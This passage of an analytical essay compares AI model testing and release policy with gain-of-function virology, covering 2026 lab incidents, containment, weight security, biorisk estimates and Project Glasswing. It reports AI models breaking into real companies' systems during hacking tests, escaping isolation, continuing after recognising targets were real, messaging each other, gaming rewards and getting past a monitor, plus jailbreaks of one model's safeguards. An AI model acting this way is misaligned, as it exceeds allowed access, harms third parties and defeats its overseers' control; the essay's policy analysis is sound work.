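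| Model | Outcome | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained user data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
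| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually realised its mistake and stopped |

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It later withdrew that judgement because it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its fuller assessment blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise, but its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

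Meta's case was similar. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that a Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service after Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, accidentally gave the model internet access. Irregular had also run the tests in Anthropic's first three incidents. In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during another Irregular exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards.

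Closing the internet connection would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the models got around the isolation themselves.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early signs of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly and began to monitor all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent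 to the computing cost of the work it covers. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later paused riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that outside testers using unreleased models with reduced safeguards should now verify that the environment is sealed, check that the task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits, and watch each run as it happens. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with its testing partner on changes. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems.

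Better containment remains necessary because the behaviour persists. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time. Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real.

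### How far these were laboratory accidents

Anthropic and its partner ran tests without confirming the environment was closed, much as CDC staff in 2014 had moved anthrax without confirming it was dead. Reporting was also slow, as it had been after the CDC's contaminated flu shipment. Irregular told the AI developers about its problem in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only in September, after a newspaper had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised Google for staying silent for months.

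But unlike a virus, OpenAI's models looked for a way out, so an environment that would contain a passive hazard may not contain a capable model. Virologists add barriers as their work gets more dangerous, whereas AI developers remove some protections for the tests most likely to go wrong, because safeguards would hide what the model can do. Removing those protections makes containment more important during testing than after release.

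The AI incidents were easier to deal with in other respects. The developers could stop their models, whereas a transmissible virus could keep spreading after an accident. The models also left transcripts that investigators could search months later.

The 2026 AI incidents are more direct evidence than the 2014 accidents because they happened while developers were measuring the hazardous capability itself. The 2014 accidents did not involve gain-of-function research.

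### Can anyone predict a capability?

The main objection to checking earlier is that nobody can know a capability before creating it. Anthropic gives this as the reason for testing models before release. Virologists make a similar complaint about funding rules. An article in Think Global Health objects that the criteria for dangerous research are subjective and require scientists to predict their results. The article is based on a review of about seven thousand papers on adding or removing biological functions.

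The objection is right that no one can predict exact results, but a check can be useful without them. Fouchier and Kawaoka did not know whether their viruses would spread between ferrets, yet anyone reading their plans could have seen that they might. An AI developer's plans are less informative. Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with general improvements, so a reviewer who read only its training goals might have missed the danger.

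Forecasts from smaller models can help with a check before creation. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's performance on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. Hacking may be one of these abilities, because an attack can require many steps to succeed in sequence, and a small model's failure at one step may reveal little about what a larger model will do.

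Tests during training need less guesswork. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and can test them and return to an earlier one. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. Tests during development also showed in August that Astra might warrant a Critical rating, and OpenAI paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security rules. The tests came well before release, but the model already had the ability by then.

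Since forecasts can be wrong and tests can come late, developers should contain a new model according to what it might plausibly do, and relax the restrictions only when test results justify doing so. If a forecast proves too pessimistic, the developer then loses money and time. Under the 2026 pathogen policy, by contrast, a forecast can make a project ineligible for federal funding.

Predicting how a model will behave is even harder than predicting its abilities. Even after testing its finished models, Anthropic did not foresee how they would behave in a badly configured exercise that could not be solved within its bounds. Developers can use a forecast of ability to decide how strong the containment should be, but not to predict whether the model will try to get out.

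### Creating a danger in order to study it

A dangerous property is easier to predict when researchers create it on purpose. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a question on an internet forum, asks whether such work in AI deserves the same caution as in virology. It also asks how anyone could test methods of detecting a dangerous ability without building part of that ability. One reply points out that all technology adds functions, so what matters is how dangerous the new function is.

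Anthropic has since run an experiment that fits the description. It trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded or allowed cheating, to find out whether cheating in training leads to worse behaviour. The resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic used another language model to simulate the tools and targets, so the attacks reached no real systems.

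The experiment produced useful evidence about a cause of the summer's incidents, and Anthropic had chosen a safer way to get it. P3CO reviewers would have asked about both the value of the evidence and the safety of the method. A similar review before training would be practical for work like this because the researchers know what they are trying to create.

### Theft before release

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. This risk begins once the weights are worth stealing, which may be before training ends. By April 2026, Anthropic had decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the weights, blocked outgoing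 traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of Astra's weights. After the Hugging Face incident, it also deactivated and encrypted the research model.

A reviewer who checks a model just before release can find out whether it is secure, but cannot make up for earlier weeks when it wasn't. Security therefore has to be a condition of training a potentially hazardous model, whether or not the developer intends to sell it.

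### The models that only staff can use

Employees may work with a model well before the public can. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models scored about 5 points higher on average than its public ones on an index of AI capability. Some employees worry about what their companies hold back. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Their fears don't measure the risk, but they deserve some weight because few other people have seen the models.

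Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the EU's AI Act may already apply to models they never release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses out of public view.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation and calls for outside evaluators with access like an employee's and limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI (Amodei, 2026). He suggests making developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help create a more capable one. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* reports that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026).

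Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the wait but would require the developer to release the model publicly during it. Brinton would likewise let developers use only publicly released models in their research. Wider use would probably expose faults that a company's own staff had missed. But requiring release is a poor remedy for a capability hazard, because a developer with a model too dangerous to sell would have to either release it or keep it out of research. If a version with safeguards counted as a release, the public would learn less about the version used inside the company.

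A waiting period that doesn't force the developer to release the model avoids that problem. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a developer register each checkpoint with an auditor and use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. This would give testers time but would not by itself have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because the models involved were in testing. The tests need their own containment rules, and someone outside the company who can check them.

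Amodei's embedded evaluators could do that job, since they would be present during testing and internal use. An OpenAI team noticed the company's agents leaving messages for each other in May, as embedded evaluators might have, but the tests went on. Evaluators would therefore also need the authority to stop a run or a direct way to reach someone who has it.

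## Can the risk of a release be estimated well enough to decide?

To decide when to stop a test or a release, evaluators need some idea of how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. Scientists tried to calculate the risk of the bird flu experiments, and two of their estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Estimates of how much AI models add to the danger of a man-made epidemic differ less, but they depend heavily on expert judgement. The largest laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025.

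### Multiplying infections, spread and deaths

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) gives the best-known estimate, for work on a transmissible, virulent flu virus in a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. It multiplies the chance that a worker becomes infected in a given year by the chance that the infection spreads widely, and then by the number of people who would die.

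| Input | Low | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infected worker per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years in the United States |
| Chance that the infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% | Simple models |
| Share of the world's population infected | 24% | 38% | Past flu pandemics |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% | A much weakened virus; reported human cases of H5N1 |

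The first two inputs give a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that such a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, and they put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

The figure of 2 million looks like a mistake. In a world of 7 billion people, the low inputs give about 17 million deaths, and 0.01 percent of 17 million is roughly the 2,000 that the paper reports. The high inputs give about 1.6 billion, slightly more than the printed figure. The final range follows from the inputs, allowing for rounding.

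An expected toll of 2,000 deaths is an average over very unequal outcomes. In 9,999 laboratory-years out of 10,000 there would be no pandemic, and in the remaining one about 17 million people would die.

The range is wide mostly because the death rate varies sixtyfold and the chance of spread varies twelvefold. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a more detailed simulation, had estimated the chance of spread at about 10 to 20 percent. The infection rate, at least, is based on recorded cases, though there were only four. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used a second set of records, from NIAID's own laboratories, where three workers became infected in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1 percent per full-time worker each year, and it raises the expected toll to between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths per worker-year.

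They offered the numbers as an illustration for others to challenge. The risk might be lower because most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might be higher because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, while all four infections occurred in level 3 laboratories.

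### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), replied that these averages left out the precautions at Erasmus Medical Center. He calculated that an infection there would spread beyond the infected worker far less often than once in 33 billion years. The steps below explain the whole gap between the two estimates.

| Fouchier's change | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
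|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, for ten workers | about 14 | No viral cases in the US record |
| Better containment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 | Effectiveness of ordinary flu vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Treatment studies |
| Infected staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumption drawing on vaccine and drug studies |
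| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 | One contact or none, instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | Assumption, partly from ferret experiments |

Several of these changes have some merit. None of the 11 laboratory infections reported to the CDC between 2004 and 2010 led to a death or another infection, according to the 2013 simulation paper. An average over all kinds of laboratories may well overstate the danger in a very careful one.

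Fouchier multiplies the factors together as if the precautions failed independently, but quarantine and drugs both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infected worker in ten notices nothing, quarantine can't cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, however well it works for the other nine. That worker gets no drugs either, so several of the reductions Fouchier multiplies together fail at once.

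Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected that a record with no viral infections doesn't establish a rate near zero. By a standard statistical rule, 2,044 laboratory-years without a case are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 percent, not far below the 0.2 percent they had started from. They also argued that this rate already partly reflects the use of vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier had counted some of their benefit twice. They thought vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

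The CDC's 2014 accidents were also a problem for Fouchier, because the people who received the dangerous samples didn't know what they had been sent and so had no reason to take precautions like those at Erasmus.

Lipsitch and Inglesby make the stronger argument. They agreed that an assessment should give careful laboratories some credit, and nobody has shown that their range applies to Erasmus. But the chance that Fouchier left something out of his model is much greater than the tiny chance he calculated, so his figure can't be a realistic estimate of the total risk.

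### What $1.1 million bought

NIH paid Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for the official assessment, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande, who led it, told NSABB that the team had quantified the risk of accidents but assessed deliberate misuse only "semi-quantitatively".

Gryphon mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones, which avoids part of the argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier. If the same laboratory studies both under the same precautions, its accident rate affects both risks and largely cancels out. But a funder who learns that one experiment is ten times as risky as another still doesn't know whether either is acceptable.

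*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes an absolute estimate from Gryphon's report, a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in American research of this kind causes a global pandemic. The top of that range equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's top figure for a single laboratory, though Gryphon's range covers the whole country. Gryphon, which had no laboratory of its own to defend, thus estimated a somewhat lower risk than the critics did, but even the bottom of its range is hundreds of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure for Erasmus.

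The figures for misuse are much weaker than those for accidents, of which laboratories have at least some record. Gryphon judged misuse about as serious as accidents, so *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles the accident figure to include it. It then assumes that three quarters of the research happens abroad and multiplies by four, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. An ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, warns that misuse is especially difficult, and perhaps impossible, to estimate with confidence because it depends on what malicious people decide to do.

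According to NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies*, Inglesby and Fouchier sat on the panel that discussed the findings, but neither side changed its position much.

### What AI models do for beginners

Estimates of AI risk have to account for misuse from the start, because the main fear is that a model will help someone make a weapon. Developers begin with capability tests, which are cheap and quick. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But a high score doesn't show that a beginner could use the model to do anything in a laboratory.

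*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that a confident answer needs both a sound account of how a model would lead to harm and a robust way to test it. It found the existing studies immature and often speculative. Researchers have since run trials that give a model to some people and not to others, and they call the difference in performance between the groups uplift.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports one such trial, in which beginners answered biology questions and did programming tasks on a computer. Those with language models got over 17 percent right, and those with only the internet got about 5 percent. The models raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold. The two groups did about equally well on one of the tests, which asked for long written answers on virology.

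*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, and its result was much less alarming. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

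Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the tasks.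 For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory. But beginners with four hours of training in using AI may not get the most out of it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

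In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants began the hands-on part of one task with a plan that could not have worked, often after the models had given them wrong advice. Of the 29 whose plan was sound, 12 succeeded. Wrong advice therefore contributed to the low success rate, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial might still find no large effect, but the old trial is poor evidence for that.

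### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Researchers mostly turn such results into a probability of disaster by asking people for estimates. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025.

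Experts had underestimated how quickly models would pass tests, but they overestimated how much passing them would help a beginner in the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was a success rate of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30 and 40 percent.

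Learning the trial's actual result changed the forecasters' view of the danger only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large man-made outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change is a reasonable response to a small trial of older models, but it also means the forecasts rest mainly on other beliefs, such as how many people would want to cause an epidemic.

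*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) made those beliefs explicit in a model with six inputs. The model covers only epidemics caused by lone attackers or very small groups. Its AI scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning an attack.

| Source | Event | Annual chance without the AI advance | With it |
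|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Man-made epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Man-made outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Each row is for a different hypothetical advance in AI. Parry and colleagues consider a case in which the trial is repeated and AI makes beginners five times as likely to succeed.

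These figures seem close compared with those in the dispute over bird flu, but the estimates behind them vary widely. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. Righetti's own range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. The estimates are also not fully independent, since Righetti used data from a forecasting survey and the Forecasting Research Institute helped to organise the review. No large attack of this kind has happened that could show which estimates are right.

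### The risk that one more model adds

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know its marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond that of the tools people already have. If a library book gives the same help, withholding the model achieves little. Both trials compared people with and without AI, which was sensible while few people had capable models. More than a billion people now use AI, so a new model should be compared with the models already available.

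That comparison will usually make the new model look safer. Suppose five releases in a row each raise the share of graduates who could make a dangerous virus by two percentage points. Each developer can truthfully report a small effect, but the five releases together produce the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario. Google's rule of taking competitors' public models into account has this weakness. A regulator could avoid it by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI.

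Marginal risk also depends on how long the other tools remain available. A company can withdraw a hosted model or improve its safeguards, so a rival that publishes weights on the grounds that the ability is already available may make a temporary danger permanent.

### Two kinds of threshold

Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold is based on how much harm people expect from a model. It might set a maximum acceptable annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Two models with the same abilities can fall on opposite sides of a risk threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, although the models' abilities had not changed.

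The public cares about risk, but developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can measure ability before a release. OpenAI needed just over three weeks to decide that Astra's hacking ability was Critical. The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and its results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. A company that waited for such a trial every time would always be deciding about old products.

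Every capability threshold still rests on an unstated judgement about risk, because someone chose that level of ability believing the danger beyond it was too great. Righetti's calculation makes the judgement explicit. Righetti estimates that the AI scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at roughly $100 billion, and compares this with the $100 billion that OpenAI's framework uses to define severe harm. Others can dispute the inputs to this calculation, which they can't do with a statement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

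However, basing release entirely on the calculated figure would be unwise, because it ranges from 0.15 to 13 percent and a developer could find defensible inputs for almost any answer. It is safer to use the estimate to set capability thresholds in advance, and to use test results to decide which protections a particular model needs.

### The neglected half of the calculation

Neither field has estimated benefits as carefully as risks. Fouchier called the benefits of his research substantial but put no number on them. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who wanted numbers for the risks, gave none for the benefits either. They did explain that only a dangerous experiment's extra benefit over other flu research counts, because a funder who turns the experiment down can spend the money on that research instead. Unexpected discoveries don't change this, because safer research can produce them too.

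Their later reply argues that one of Fouchier's defenses of the experiments also implies that they are less useful. He had said that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. If only one such virus in four is dangerous to people, the risk falls to a quarter, but health officials who use the findings to choose which natural viruses to worry about will be wrong at least three times out of four.

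A rough calculation shows how much the missing estimate of benefits matters. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. If a typical one killed 17 million people, the average would be about 570,000 deaths a year. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of 2,000 expected deaths, a laboratory's work would have to prevent about one in 280 of those pandemic deaths to offset its risk, which is a lot for one laboratory but not absurd. At their highest estimate of 1.4 million, even preventing every natural flu pandemic would not offset the risk.

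The benefits of AI models are easier to count in security than in biology. Anthropic's public tally of flaws found and patched is a start, although nobody knows how many attacks those patches prevented. The biological forecasts and Righetti's model cover only harm. The trials could help measure both harm and benefit, since learning laboratory skills faster is a benefit when the student means no harm, but none of the estimates includes a value for that benefit.

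### When the estimates differ by a factor of millions

The high estimate largely determines the expected number of deaths unless there is very good reason to dismiss it, so picking a figure in the middle is a mistake. Someone who was 99 percent sure that Fouchier was right, and gave Lipsitch and Inglesby the remaining 1 percent, would still face 20 to 14,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Finding Fouchier's model more plausible than theirs is therefore not enough to call the risk negligible.

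The same reasoning could let anyone block a project by inventing a frightening number, so an estimate should carry weight only if evidence supports it. Lipsitch and Inglesby based theirs on recorded infections and past pandemics. Estimates of AI misuse are based on test scores and a few trials, with almost no data on how many people would attempt an attack. That gap makes the upper ends of these estimates easier to doubt without making the lower ends more certain.

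When risk estimates disagree, it often helps to find the input that causes the disagreement and measure it. In the dispute over bird flu research, a lot depends on how many laboratory infections go unnoticed. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that many laboratories didn't routinely test their staff's blood for signs of past infection. Regular screening would supply the missing figure and catch some infections before they spread. Researchers are still modelling how much it could help, as in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. For AI, the most useful next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more participants, and to add a third group using last year's models. Comparing the groups would measure marginal risk directly.

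Some precautions are worth taking under almost any of the estimates. Screening orders for synthetic DNA costs little compared with an epidemic, and it works whether the customer learned from a model or a textbook. The decision is harder when the only effective precaution is to give up the benefit, as with a ban on an experiment or on publishing a model's weights. The estimates matter most in these cases, and it also matters who makes them. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and held a patent related to flu research, and AI developers have far more money at stake. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct the risk assessment. Governments could apply the same rule to AI by paying for the trials themselves and publishing the assumptions behind any figure they use.

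## What does delay buy if others will soon have the same capability?

Delay helps when defenders can protect themselves before the capability spreads. Some precautions are worth taking regardless of the estimates, but holding back a model may not be one of them if a rival can soon publish something just as capable. Critics conclude that restriction is pointless because attackers get the capability anyway, and until then most defenders go without a tool that would have helped them. The usual reply is that a few months are valuable if defenders use them.

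Suppose a comparable model will appear in five months. A bank that needs six weeks to repair its systems gains a great deal from the delay, but one that needs two years gains very little. Where harm builds up steadily, as with fraud, delay helps even if nobody prepares, because fewer crimes occur each month without the tool. But delay does little about a single catastrophe, such as an epidemic, unless somebody uses the time to make it less likely or less deadly.

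### How far behind the open models were

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 but held back its weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published the weights on 28 August, according to the article *GLM-5.3* (2026) on the German AI news site KIberblick, so anyone could download the model less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

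The open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, succeeding in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but well behind both at exploiting them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, it also carried out some multi-stage attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

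Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

The five-month gap is between one restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and one open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in one field. Anthropic had been training Mythos Preview since at least February, so the gap is longer if measured from when the ability first existed. The leading companies had also advanced in the meantime. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating four days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Other open models were close behind GLM-5.3 or level with it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1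 Pro, even after Moonshot cut hacking material from the model's training. No comparable figure exists for hazardous biological abilities, so a developer shouldn't assume the gap there is also five months.

Some experts thought the restrictions achieved little even before GLM-5.3 appeared. Alex Stamos thought the bypass behind the Commerce Department's June letter posed no risks beyond those of other public models, though he was judging one bypass of Fable's safeguards, not everything Fable could do. Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling it simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

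Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, partly supports them. It acknowledges that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse at exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The restriction therefore probably delayed the spread of the ability to build attacks much more than the spread of the ability to find flaws.

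It is still unclear how much harm followed the public release of the weights. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of any such public link does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims often discover break-ins late and may never learn which model the attacker used.

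### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is the best test so far of whether defenders can use such a delay. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's later figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

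Outsiders can't count the partners' repairs, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without the fix appearing in Anthropic's public record (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). But there are some signs of rapid work. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos (Emberson, *Disclosed CVEs*, 2026).

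The record is much clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The figures below come from Anthropic's May report, its dashboard in November, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), where the security researcher Patrick Garrity recorded the dashboard's numbers in September.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
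| Known patches | 75 (serious flaws only) | 421 | 629 |

The September count appeared within two weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so open-source programmers had patched fewer than 2 percent of the candidates when attackers could first download a comparable model.

Between September and November they patched another 208, or about 25 a week. On 2 November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. At 25 a week, patching them all would take more than three years.

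The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms, and many reports were only weeks old. Claude also overstates how serious flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the programmers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious, compared with 51.3 percent for the programmers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

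VulnCheck, a security company where Garrity works, counts only 217 repairs, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. According to KIberblick, both figures come from Anthropic's records. The ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard includes every patch Anthropic knows of, whether or not anyone replied to its report. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Either most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or the patches arrived in time, as early access is meant to ensure.

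Other steps in fixing a flaw take longer than writing the patch. Somebody first has to reproduce the flaw, check whether a fix already exists and write a report, and then a volunteer has to find time for it. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably leaves out flaws that were still waiting. Several volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public Claude model and a new scanning tool. KIberblick's publisher runs a small scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and says that software projects have fixed the flaws in 80 percent of its 120 reports.

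The delay was long enough for large companies to make many repairs, but much too short for open-source volunteers. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. That change was overdue, because more early access would mainly have added to the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed.

### Attackers and defenders since 2020

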